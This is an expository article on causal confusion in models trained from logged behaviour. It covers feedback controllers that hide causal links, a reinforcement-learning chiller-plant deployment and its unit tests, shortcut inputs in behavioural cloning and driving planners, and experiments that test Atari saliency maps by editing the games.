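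Adding earlier values of each variable to a statistical model allows the same kind of comparison. *When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 philosophy paper, accepts that these lagged values can separate causal paths that unfold over several steps. But they can fail when a cause's effect changes sign with a hidden state. For example, if more predators reduce the growth of their prey in one ecological phase but are associated with higher growth in another, the two effects can average out over a long log. The paper points to methods that reconstruct a system's hidden state from lagged copies of one variable and look for causes in the shape of the system's trajectories. Critics have found that these methods can fail when the series are short or noisy, or when the variables share a periodic driver, such as the daily cycle of sun and occupancy in most buildings.

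Weinberger's own reply is that the missing correlations correctly reflect the causal relations at the time scale where they are missing. The example is the Watt governor, a spindle with weighted arms that regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the throttle, which slows the engine. In a causal model of the first moments after a disturbance, engine speed affects the angle of the arms, which affects the steam supply and, through it, the speed. In a model of the settled engine, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed, so the arrow between speed and angle is reversed. Each model matches the correlations at its own time scale, and faithfulness fails only if someone extends the short-term model until the engine has settled. The extended model then contains an unbroken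 causal chain from a brief change in workload to a much later speed, even though the two are uncorrelated.

Weinberger holds that turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature. That seems right as long as the thermostat is working, because the dial sets that temperature. But the model of the settled room assumes an intact control loop, and removing a sensor breaks the loop. Predicting what happens next requires the short-term model.

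*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that, under an assumption weaker than faithfulness, experiments that set variables from outside can identify a causal structure even when stabilising pathways cancel its correlations. Kennaway points out that this is difficult in practice, because setting the temperature of a controlled room requires overpowering the heating, which pushes the system outside its normal operation. The controller will cancel a weaker push like any other disturbance.

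The results can also be puzzling. A candle placed beside a thermostat cools the rest of the room because the furnace turns down, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for the cause in the furnace. Still, the candle exposes a link from sensed temperature to heating that didn't show in the log. An engineer with access to the software can expose the same link without working against the controller, by changing the temperature reading that reaches the policy and leaving the room alone. The whole-run effect replaces an input in this way.

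### A cooling plant and a model that ignored the controls

The same problem appeared in a commercial project that trained a model on the logs of a working controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane took over control of the chiller plants at two sites. A chiller plant cools the water that air-conditions a building. Normally, fixed rules determine which machines run and their target temperatures and flow rates.

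Every five minutes, the replacement gave a neural network 50 measurements from the plant and a candidate action made up of 12 settings. The network predicted the resulting energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The software scored up to 100,000 candidates and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the limits. Its choice therefore depended on how the predictions changed with the action.

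At first, the network's predictions often didn't change when the settings did. The team had less than a year of logs from the old rules, which were deterministic and kept many settings constant. The network could predict energy use well from the measurements alone, so training didn't penalise it for ignoring the settings.

A small example shows why such a log cannot correct the model. Suppose a plant's true energy use is 3L − a, where L is the cooling load and a is the speed of a fan that helps the chillers run efficiently. If the rules always set a = L, every entry in the log shows an energy use of 2L. The formulas 2L, 3L − a and L + a all fit the log perfectly, but they predict that one more unit of fan speed will change energy use by 0, −1 and +1, respectively.

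Luo and colleagues found the fault by sensitivity analysis, changing one action input while holding all the others fixed and watching the prediction. They then turned this check into a set of unit tests, which in software engineering are small automatic checks with known answers. The answers came from cooling engineers and from careful comparisons within the historical data. For instance, at similar outdoor temperatures, two chillers used more energy than one when the load was about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), and less than one when the load was 800 tons. A typical test started from a recorded moment with the chillers set to 42°F, moved that setting half a degree in each direction and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change.

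The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\frac{\left|\text{predicted change}_{d,r} - \text{expected change}_{d,r}\right|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

Here r indexes the relationships and d indexes the data points, and the norm puts the relationships on a common scale. This score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

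To make the network use the actions, the team cut down its other inputs. For each prediction, they started with the few actions that engineers knew affected it directly. They then added a handful of measurements that had high importance scores and that they knew were not significant confounders (variables that influence both the action and the outcome). They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. They also divided the network into separate parts so that predictions of water flow and energy use, for example, could use different inputs.

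The team accepted that the selection sometimes raised the ordinary prediction error. That error measured how well the model predicted what happened under the old rules, but the new controller needed predictions of what would happen if it acted differently. A measurement that reveals which action the old rules would have chosen improves predictions under those rules, but can lead the network to neglect the action itself.

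Removing inputs can also make a model predict the wrong direction of an effect. In the fan example, a model without L learns the formula 2a, so it predicts that a faster fan will raise energy use, when it would actually lower it. The model responds strongly to the fan, so a test of sensitivity alone would pass it. The team's tests compared the size and direction of each response with an expected value, so they could catch this error if the engineers had the expected value right.

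Feature selection was not enough for some actions. The network still hadn't learned how the number of condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from the new controller, which deliberately varied its actions and so, in effect, intervened on the plant's settings. They discarded the old logs, even though these held about ten times as much data. Luo and colleagues suggest that the old rules had tied the actions too closely to the measurements for the model to separate their effects.

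The live trials lasted about three months at each site. The new controller and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The new controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the 9 per cent figure for the university campus and the 13 per cent figure for the mixed-use commercial building. Trane's rules had been tuned before the trials, so savings might be larger at an average plant.

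Some of the savings came from actions much like using the fan in the example. The controller sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than under the old rules, which used more power in the towers but saved more than that in the chillers.

These results show that the whole system worked, but not how much the unit tests or the choice of inputs contributed, because the trials were too short and the conditions too variable to run versions without them. The model also predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the unit tests couldn't check later effects. Switching a chiller on or off has consequences for at least two hours, because the plant limits how often it may start and stop, so the team left the number of chillers to hand-written rules.

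### Later work on models that neglect actions

A model of a second building had the same fault. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained several models to forecast the temperatures of three connected zones over three days. A standard recurrent network had an average error of 1.27 degrees, compared with 1.79 for a simple physical model. But its forecasts were almost the same whether they gave it heating, cooling or no power in one zone. It sometimes forecast a lower temperature with heating on than with cooling on.

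Di Natale and colleagues suspect that the network had learned the closed-loop response. All the controllers that had run the building aimed for a comfortable temperature and reacted to the weather in similar ways, so the weather was enough to predict the result. Adding a training penalty for forecasts that fall when heating rises made little difference. The penalty has the form max(0, −∂T/∂u), where T is the forecast temperature and u the heating power, so it is zero for a model that doesn't respond to heating.

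They solved this by building the direction of the effect into the network's structure, so that more heating always raises the forecast. These networks had errors between 1.17 and 1.25 degrees, so the team didn't have to give up accuracy in this building, whereas Luo and colleagues sometimes did. However, getting the direction right doesn't guarantee that the size of the effect is right. The simple physical model also had the correct direction built in, and it too found no significant effect of heating or cooling.

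More recent studies find this fault in *world models*, which are learned simulators that predict what will happen after an action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state the problem in general form. If T(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and the logs come from a policy π, then the logs follow

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

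which no longer contains the action. Where the policy nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can fit the logs by learning T^π and neglecting its action input. Nam and colleagues swapped in other actions while holding the state fixed and measured how far the predictions moved. In four simulated tasks, the models responded less in the regions where the task's goal had most constrained the recorded behaviour, such as the approach to a block that a robot was about to push.

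A model with no action input can even score higher on ordinary prediction accuracy. In a simulated robot task, *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025) compared models that received the action with video models that did not. With 500 training demonstrations, the video model predicted future images more accurately. Its fault appeared only in a separate test, which measured how much accuracy fell when random actions replaced the true ones. The model with actions lost 6.29 decibels of image quality, while replacing the action cannot affect a model that never receives it.

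Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a test that needs no engineer to supply the expected answers. They nudge an action in a simulator, record the true change Δ in the outcome, and compare it with the change Δ̂ that the model predicts:

$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A model scores 1 if it doesn't respond to the action and 0 if it is perfect. One model was trained on an expert's runs and another on similar runs with random noise added to the actions. The two had similar errors in predicting the state, but the model trained with noise predicted the effects of actions about 16 per cent better in a pushing task and 48 per cent better in a peg-insertion task. This agrees with the cooling team's preference for exploratory data. The test requires resetting the world to exactly the same state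 and trying again, so for now it works only in simulation.

Noise in the actions also helps with the harder problem of recorded actions that respond to something the model cannot observe. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) states that a model trained on logs can give an action's average effect only if, once the model's inputs are known, the recorded action carries no further information about hidden disturbances. A skipper who feels a current and steers against it violates this condition if the log omits the current. Kennaway's thermostat also violates it if the log omits the weather. A model fitted to the thermostat's heating and temperature would estimate that heating has no effect, however long the log.

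Evidence from working plants has grown more slowly. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports that data-centre logs from routine, rule-based control still cover few combinations of states and actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that studies rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a cooling-valve controller that learns continuously on site, lists the project by Luo and colleagues as one of only a few real deployments of reinforcement learning in building climate control.

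## Imitating drivers: inputs that predict the action but do not help to drive

Where the cooling team used logs to train a model of the plant, *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the recorded actions themselves. Given an expert's observations x_t and actions a_t, it looks for the policy π that minimises

$$\sum_t \ell\bigl(\pi(x_t),\,a_t\bigr)$$

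where ℓ is a prediction error. This needs no reward, no simulator and no practice on the road, which makes it attractive for driving. The usual check is to compute the same error on recordings held back from training, which is an open-loop test.

A policy can pass that check and still be unable to drive. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking in the recordings well from the light alone. On the road, this network won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something presses the brake. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to learn from the pedestrian instead, and it drives well despite receiving less information.

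The common name for this failure is *causal confusion*. The light is an effect of braking, and the network treats it as a cause.

### How past actions create predictors

In the recordings, no arrow runs from the light to the driver's next action. The two are correlated because both go back to the same pedestrian:

$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow a_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow a_t$$

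More generally, the previous state and action affect everything in the current observation, but only some of those variables affect the expert's next action. The others are nuisance variables, which can still predict that action. When the clone drives, the light affects its action, though it did not affect the expert's. The clone's action then determines the next state of the light, which determines its next action, regardless of the pedestrian.

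Cloning can strongly favour the driver's previous action as an input, even when it does not help to drive. Suppose a driver chooses between braking and accelerating ten times a second, spends equal time on each, and switches three times a minute. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong on 3 of the 600 decisions in a minute, while a policy that uses the view of the road and is right 97 per cent of the time is wrong on 18. The correlation with the driver's current action is 0.99 for the previous action and 0.94 for the road-based policy's output, so cloning favours repetition. But a car that repeats its own last action never switches, so if it starts at a standstill with the brake on, it stays there. The road-based policy corrects most of its errors a tenth of a second later.

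### Adding the previous action on purpose

de Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the game screen. In the control version, random noise replaced the extra number, or the screen stayed as it was. Both versions used the same demonstrations and the same network design, and both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations.

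The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the policies without it or never matched them. In Pong, adding the digit lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward in play.

For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues also computed the mutual information, a general measure of dependence, between each input and the expert's action. The previous action scored 0.654 bits. The two inputs that the expert really used scored 0.707 and 0.377, so this score ranks a useless input above a necessary one. The standard statistical correction is to hold the previous state and action fixed and measure again. All three scores then fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs is a cause. They fell because MountainCar has no randomness. The previous state and action completely determine the current state, so the current state adds no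 information, and the task violates faithfulness, as the thermostat does.

Evidence from more realistic driving comes from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which trained clones in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some received the car's recent path as well as an overhead view of the scene. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results:

| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
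|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with history predicted human driving better but drove worse. The collision counts vary so widely that they would be weak evidence alone, but the distance and intervention results also show worse driving. The gap remained even though training included deliberate disturbances to the expert's driving, a common way to teach recovery from mistakes.

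History harms driving here because the policy is trained to predict recorded actions. *Monocular Plan View Networks* predicts that the same history would be very useful to a planner or to reinforcement learning. An extra input can never make the best possible policy worse at the task, because that policy can ignore it.

### Finding the causes by running the loop

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is close to a whole-run effect, computed for many inputs at once. They give every input k a switch G_k, which is 1 if the policy may use the input and 0 if it may not. Then they train one network on the demonstrations with the switches set at random:

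$$\pi_G(x) = f\bigl(x \odot G,\; G\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each input is multiplied by its switch. The network also receives the switches, so unlike most trained networks, it can distinguish a missing reading from a real zero. After training, it contains a policy for every subset of the inputs.

The next step is to run these policies. Each run uses one setting of the switches and yields one return, R_G. A linear regression then fits

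$$R_G \approx \sum_k w_k\,G_k + b$$

so that w_k estimates how much input k adds to the return of a whole run. The search tries settings with high predicted returns more often, refits the weights after every run, and finally keeps the most promising setting. The linear form matters because the number of subsets doubles with each input. For Pong, another network first compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which have more than a billion subsets. The price is the assumption that an input contributes the same amount whichever other inputs are present.

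In MountainCar and Hopper, the search took tens of runs to find the true causes and drop the previous action. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy it found performed as well as a clone trained on compressed screens without the digit. When de Haan and colleagues varied the parts of the Pong image that the search had rejected, the digit changed but the ball and paddles did not move.

The search works best when each input carries one kind of information. Mixing the three MountainCar inputs by a random rotation lowered the reward after 30 runs from −137 to −145.

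De Haan and colleagues also tried a version that does not use the return. They found the states where the subset policies disagreed most, asked the expert what to do there, and kept the inputs whose policy best matched the answers. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. They suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. It measures one step at a time and counts an error that loses the game the same as a harmless one.

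### Copycats and stopped cars

A policy can work out its previous action without a brake light or a printed digit by comparing two consecutive camera frames. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it wherever an expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal past actions.

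Researchers tested whether clones, policies trained to imitate an expert, learn to repeat their own previous actions. They used six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions from the last two steps but no velocities. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the nine before it. If a clone had learned to repeat itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and this was true for all six robots. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

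Removing the earlier frame would prevent the clones from over-relying on it, but they need it to estimate how fast the robots are moving. The HalfCheetah clone scored −38 with one frame and 820 with two.

Wen and colleagues therefore keep the history and filter it. One part of the policy, the encoder, condenses the frames into a summary e_t, from which the rest of the policy chooses an action. During training, an adversary network tries to recover the expert's previous action from this summary, and the encoder learns to prevent it. Since successive actions are similar, erasing everything about a_{t−1} would also erase much of what the policy needs to predict a_t. So the adversary receives the correct current action as well, and the encoder maximises the remaining uncertainty

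$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t,\, a_t)$$

This removes from the summary only the information about the previous action that the current action does not already provide. A second technique adds noise to the summary and penalises the amount of information in it.

In Hopper, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, while the error in predicting the expert's next action grew about tenfold. An engineer choosing between the two policies by held-out error would have picked the worse one. Using both devices together raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The method worked much less well on the Humanoid robot, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with image inputs.

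Speed causes a similar problem for cars. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues (2019) trained clones on recordings of a programmed expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. A stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the *inertia problem*. A run counted as a failure of this kind if the car had not tried to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

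The share of such failures grew as the training set grew from 2 hours of driving to 100. Training on only 10 hours gave the best results on most of the tests. The extra hours mostly repeated situations already in the data, such as waiting at red lights.

The speedometer reading can't simply be removed, because the policy needs it to choose whether to speed up or slow down to reach a desired speed. Codevilla and colleagues instead made the image-processing part of the network predict the car's speed from the picture, which encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as free space ahead and the state of traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, although some cars still got stuck.

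The random seed also affected how the networks failed. Of two networks with the same design and data but different seeds, one crashed more, and the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard. An importance score computed for one may not hold for the other.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. They point out that a confounder makes the observed relation between state and action differ from the one an experiment would show. They found no true confounder in the experiments they examined, because every relevant variable was observed. They instead blame *covariate shift*, a difference between the inputs a model meets in training and those it meets in use. Feedback causes the shift here, because the clone's mistakes change the inputs it receives later.

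The shift can be harmful even when errors are rare. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and doesn't know how to recover, one early mistake can spoil every step that follows. Over T steps, the worst-case expected number of mistakes from cloning therefore grows as T²ε, while a policy that has learned to recover can keep it to Tε. With one error in 10,000 steps and a run of 1,000 steps, cloning could average 100 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 for the policy that can recover. The best-known way to learn to recover is DAgger, an algorithm that repeatedly asks the expert what to do in the states the learner has reached.

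On this view, the remedy depends on the data and the network. Plain cloning is enough if the network can represent the expert's rule exactly and the data are plentiful and varied. Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator can replace further questions to the expert if the network cannot represent the rule exactly but the expert sometimes visits every state that the clone will reach. One of their methods runs the clone in the simulator and gives more weight to recorded examples that resemble the states the clone visits.

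They found that cloning did well on the standard versions of common test tasks. With 25 demonstrations, clones scored −107.8 in MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper against 3,554. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including the one by de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning did poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of model.

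Both sides accept that a clone can come to rely on an input that predicts the expert's actions but misleads the clone once its own actions determine that input. They disagree about whether better cloning would fix this. In the earlier calculation, watching the road and repeating the last action differ in three decisions a minute. With unlimited data and a network that can judge the road perfectly, those three would be enough to distinguish them, which supports Spencer and colleagues. A result in de Haan and colleagues' own appendix also supports them: GAIL, which trains by running the learner and comparing its behaviour with the expert's, did about equally well with and without the extra input.

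The inertia problem got worse with more data, so it is harder to reconcile with advice to collect more. But that advice depends on the data being varied, and these hundred hours came from one programmed driver in one simulated town.

In at least one case, no amount of data helps. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, add a small correcting network to a large robot policy that they leave unchanged. When a human operator takes over, the correcting network learns the difference between the human's action and the one the large policy intended:

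$$\Delta^{*} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

If the correcting network receives a_base as an input, it can reproduce the term −a_base exactly by copying that input with its sign flipped, which cancels the large policy's contribution. The network must then learn the human's whole action from a handful of takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this makes the problem identical to plain behavioural cloning, whatever the training set. They therefore withhold a_base. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10 to 53.3 per cent. They regard this whole family of failures as a persistent risk in imitation learning.

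### Planning without cameras

Many recent driving systems use nuScenes, a dataset of about a thousand scenes recorded by cars in Boston and Singapore. At each test moment, a planner receives the recorded sensor data and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The main score, usually called the L2 error, is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. A separate score measures how often the predicted path would hit something.

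*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network with no cameras or other view of the world. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, about 20 per cent lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD, a leading planner that used cameras as well as the same kinds of motion data. The small network collided slightly more often, in 0.19 per cent of cases against VAD's 0.14, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

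Part of the network's success came from a command input based on the recorded car's future movement. The command was "left" or "right" whenever the car would move more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds. Adding it reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and offer it only as evidence against the test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past positions from the small network's inputs, because those came from a human driver and a car driving itself would have only its own. The network still had an average error of 0.35 metres. They then altered the inputs of a version of VAD that used *ego status* (the car's velocity, acceleration and rate of turning) for planning. The table uses their finer collision check, and its last column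 shows how often the predicted path crossed the edge of the road.

| Change to VAD's inputs | Average L2 error, metres | Collisions, per cent | Road-edge crossings, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank cameras, VAD could no longer detect any objects or map features, yet its plans changed little. A wrong speed ruined them.

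These masking scores correctly show that this planner's plans depend mostly on ego status. They don't show which inputs are needed for driving. A car has to detect a pedestrian to stop for one, whether or not this planner has learned to use that information.

The cameras' effect over a whole run could also be small if the planner drives about equally badly with and without them. So it is worth checking how well the policy drives with all its inputs before interpreting any ranking of them.

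The choice of moments and metrics also makes the cameras look less important than they are. Li and colleagues found that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing the present motion is usually right. They trained a simple camera-based planner with and without also training it to recognise the map. Learning the map raised the planner's average error from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. But in turns, which make up only about 13 per cent of the test, it reduced the collision rate from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent. An average over all moments gives little weight to the few in which knowing the road layout prevents a crash.

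The planners also rank differently on road-edge crossings. The network with only ego status had the lowest average L2 error of the three, but it crossed the edge in 2.93 per cent of cases, compared with 2.47 for VAD and 1.59 for UniAD, another camera-based planner. This metric can also be misleading, as the bottom row of the table shows, because a planner whose inputs indicate that the car is stationary plans to stay where it is and so rarely leaves the road.

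### Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving

An open-loop test puts the car back on the human's path, pointing the right way, before every prediction. Suppose the planner always continues straight ahead at the current speed, and the road bends gently with a radius of 500 metres. At 10 metres per second, its prediction is off by 0.1 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three. The average error of about 0.5 metres compares well with the figures above. In a closed loop, the car is never put back, so after ten seconds it is about 10 metres off the road's line.

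Some researchers still defend the open-loop test. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), which introduces a camera-based planner called UAD, argues that the test data and the metrics are at fault. The ordinary metrics still separate good planners from bad ones in turns, where UniAD collided in 0.73 per cent of right turns and UAD in 0.33 per cent. Open-loop tests are also quick, so developers can try many ideas.

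The same paper reports closed-loop tests of planners on long routes through a simulated town in CARLA. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Planner | Open-loop error on nuScenes, metres | Closed-loop driving score | Share of route completed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 | 11.45 | 83.15 |
| VAD | 1.22 | 30.31 | 75.20 |
| UAD | 0.90 | 71.63 | 94.44 |

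These three planners rank in the same order on open-loop error and driving score, which supports the defence. But UAD's error is only about a quarter lower than VAD's, while its driving score is more than twice as high. The comparison also leaves out the hardest case for an open-loop test, a planner that relies on ego status alone.

Codevilla and colleagues' clone, one of the best of its time on CARLA's original benchmark, completed only 7 per cent of these routes.

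*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between open-loop replay, reactive simulation and intermediate tests. In reactive simulations such as Bench2Drive, other road users respond to the car. NAVSIM, an intermediate test, simulates the planned path against real sensor recordings, but the surrounding traffic doesn't react. WOD-E2E adds rare situations and human ratings of the planned paths.

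Guan and colleagues warn that a planner may score well in open-loop tests by using ego status as a shortcut, and that these scores cannot measure how well it recovers from its own mistakes. They class the evidence for UniAD and VAD as mainly open-loop or otherwise limited. Closed-loop simulation also has weaknesses, because simulated scenes differ from real ones, results vary from run to run, and the tests require a lot of computation. They therefore advise comparing planners only within the same kind of test.

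Even an average closed-loop score can hide reliance on the wrong inputs. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar driving situations with altered versions. Some planners with strong overall scores did much worse on the altered versions, which suggests they had learned correlations in their training data rather than concepts such as free space.

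## Atari agents: saliency maps tested by changing the game

Researchers can easily replay an Atari game and edit it between runs by hiding an object, moving a wall or changing a number on the display. Agents for these games are usually trained by reinforcement learning to choose joystick moves from recent screen images, with the game's points as their reward. A screen has thousands of pixels, so importance scores are usually presented as saliency maps.

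### How to compute a map

Early work mostly used the *Jacobian map*, which shows the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to read, because the pixel changes behind a gradient often have no physical meaning. They blur one small spot of the screen instead. For a spot centred on (i, j) in frame I_t, the altered frame is

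$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I_t) \odot M_{ij}$$

where A(I_t) is a blurred copy of the frame, M_ij is a soft-edged mask around the spot, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A blurred ball is still on the screen, but its position is less certain. The network has two outputs: an *actor*, which rates each possible move, and a *critic*, which estimates the return V. Each output gets its own map:

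$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

π_u stands for the actor's ratings of all the moves. The blur affects only the current frame, so the network's memory of earlier frames is unchanged.

An *object map* removes a whole object, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, by painting over it in the background colour. It then compares the estimated value of the chosen move â with and without the object:

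$$S = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$$

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls an object "good" if removing it lowers this estimate and "bad" if removing it raises the estimate.

The critic's map and the object map use estimates of the return from a single altered frame, without playing the game on from there, so they don't test an input's long-run importance. The estimates are also for a game that matches the altered frame. Painting out a ghost raises Q because a game without that ghost would be easier, but an agent that couldn't see a ghost that was still there would do worse. The object map can therefore give a ghost a negative score even when seeing the ghost has a large positive effect on the return.

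### What people inferred from the maps

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the blur map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around above it. The critic's map suddenly highlighted the far left of the wall and kept highlighting it for about 70 frames, which they took as the start of a "tunneling mode".

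Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers that cited the main kinds of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus. In 40 (87 per cent), they also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three of the 46 (7 per cent). Some of the others seem hard to refute by any experiment, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. To test their suspicion that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, researchers put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent left it uneaten.

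### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues then ran three tests of their own in a version of the Atari games whose internal state they could edit. They changed the state and let the game draw the screen, so the agent's input never contained a blurred patch or a hole.

The first test examined whether a Breakout agent recognises tunnels and aims at them. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks and tunnel were shifted left, and strengthened when they were shifted right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, also changed the saliency pattern.

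This is good evidence against the general claim about tunnels, but it does not show that the map was wrong about the network. An agent that usually digs in one place may respond less to a tunnel elsewhere. The test also measured only saliency, so it has no bearing on long-run effects. Measuring those would require playing on and counting how often the ball went through the moved tunnel, or how many points the agent scored.

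The test on Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies, did measure reward. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, although a person could play without looking at it. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. They altered the score display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. At each step they calculated the difference in reward and the difference in the score's saliency between the altered and unaltered runs. The table gives the correlation between these two differences.

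| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four manipulations changed the reward, typically because the agent died early, but saliency on the score stayed close to its original course. Atrey and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for three of the object map's four correlations, although they call all but one of the four insignificant. These p-values match what 1,000 independent points would give, but successive steps of a game are far from independent. In any case, the largest correlation in the table accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variance.

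The maps correctly indicated that the displayed score influenced this agent, but they could not show how much harm a particular change would do. That harm depends on where the enemies are and whether the agent can recover from a wrong turn. One-step importance scores leave out this part of the chain rule. But the test doesn't show that saliency ranks inputs wrongly, because it altered only the displayed score and never compared the damage with that from hiding an enemy or the player's figure.

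Two details of the design also weaken the result. When an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps. Reward and saliency then both fell below their values in a run that continued, which can create a correlation between them that has nothing to do with the score. The score of 3,000 is also 15 times the highest number used in the random and fixed conditions, so the agent had probably rarely or never seen a score that high. A score of zero is equally unusual late in a game, when much of the maze has been covered. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from the agent's response to impossible screens.

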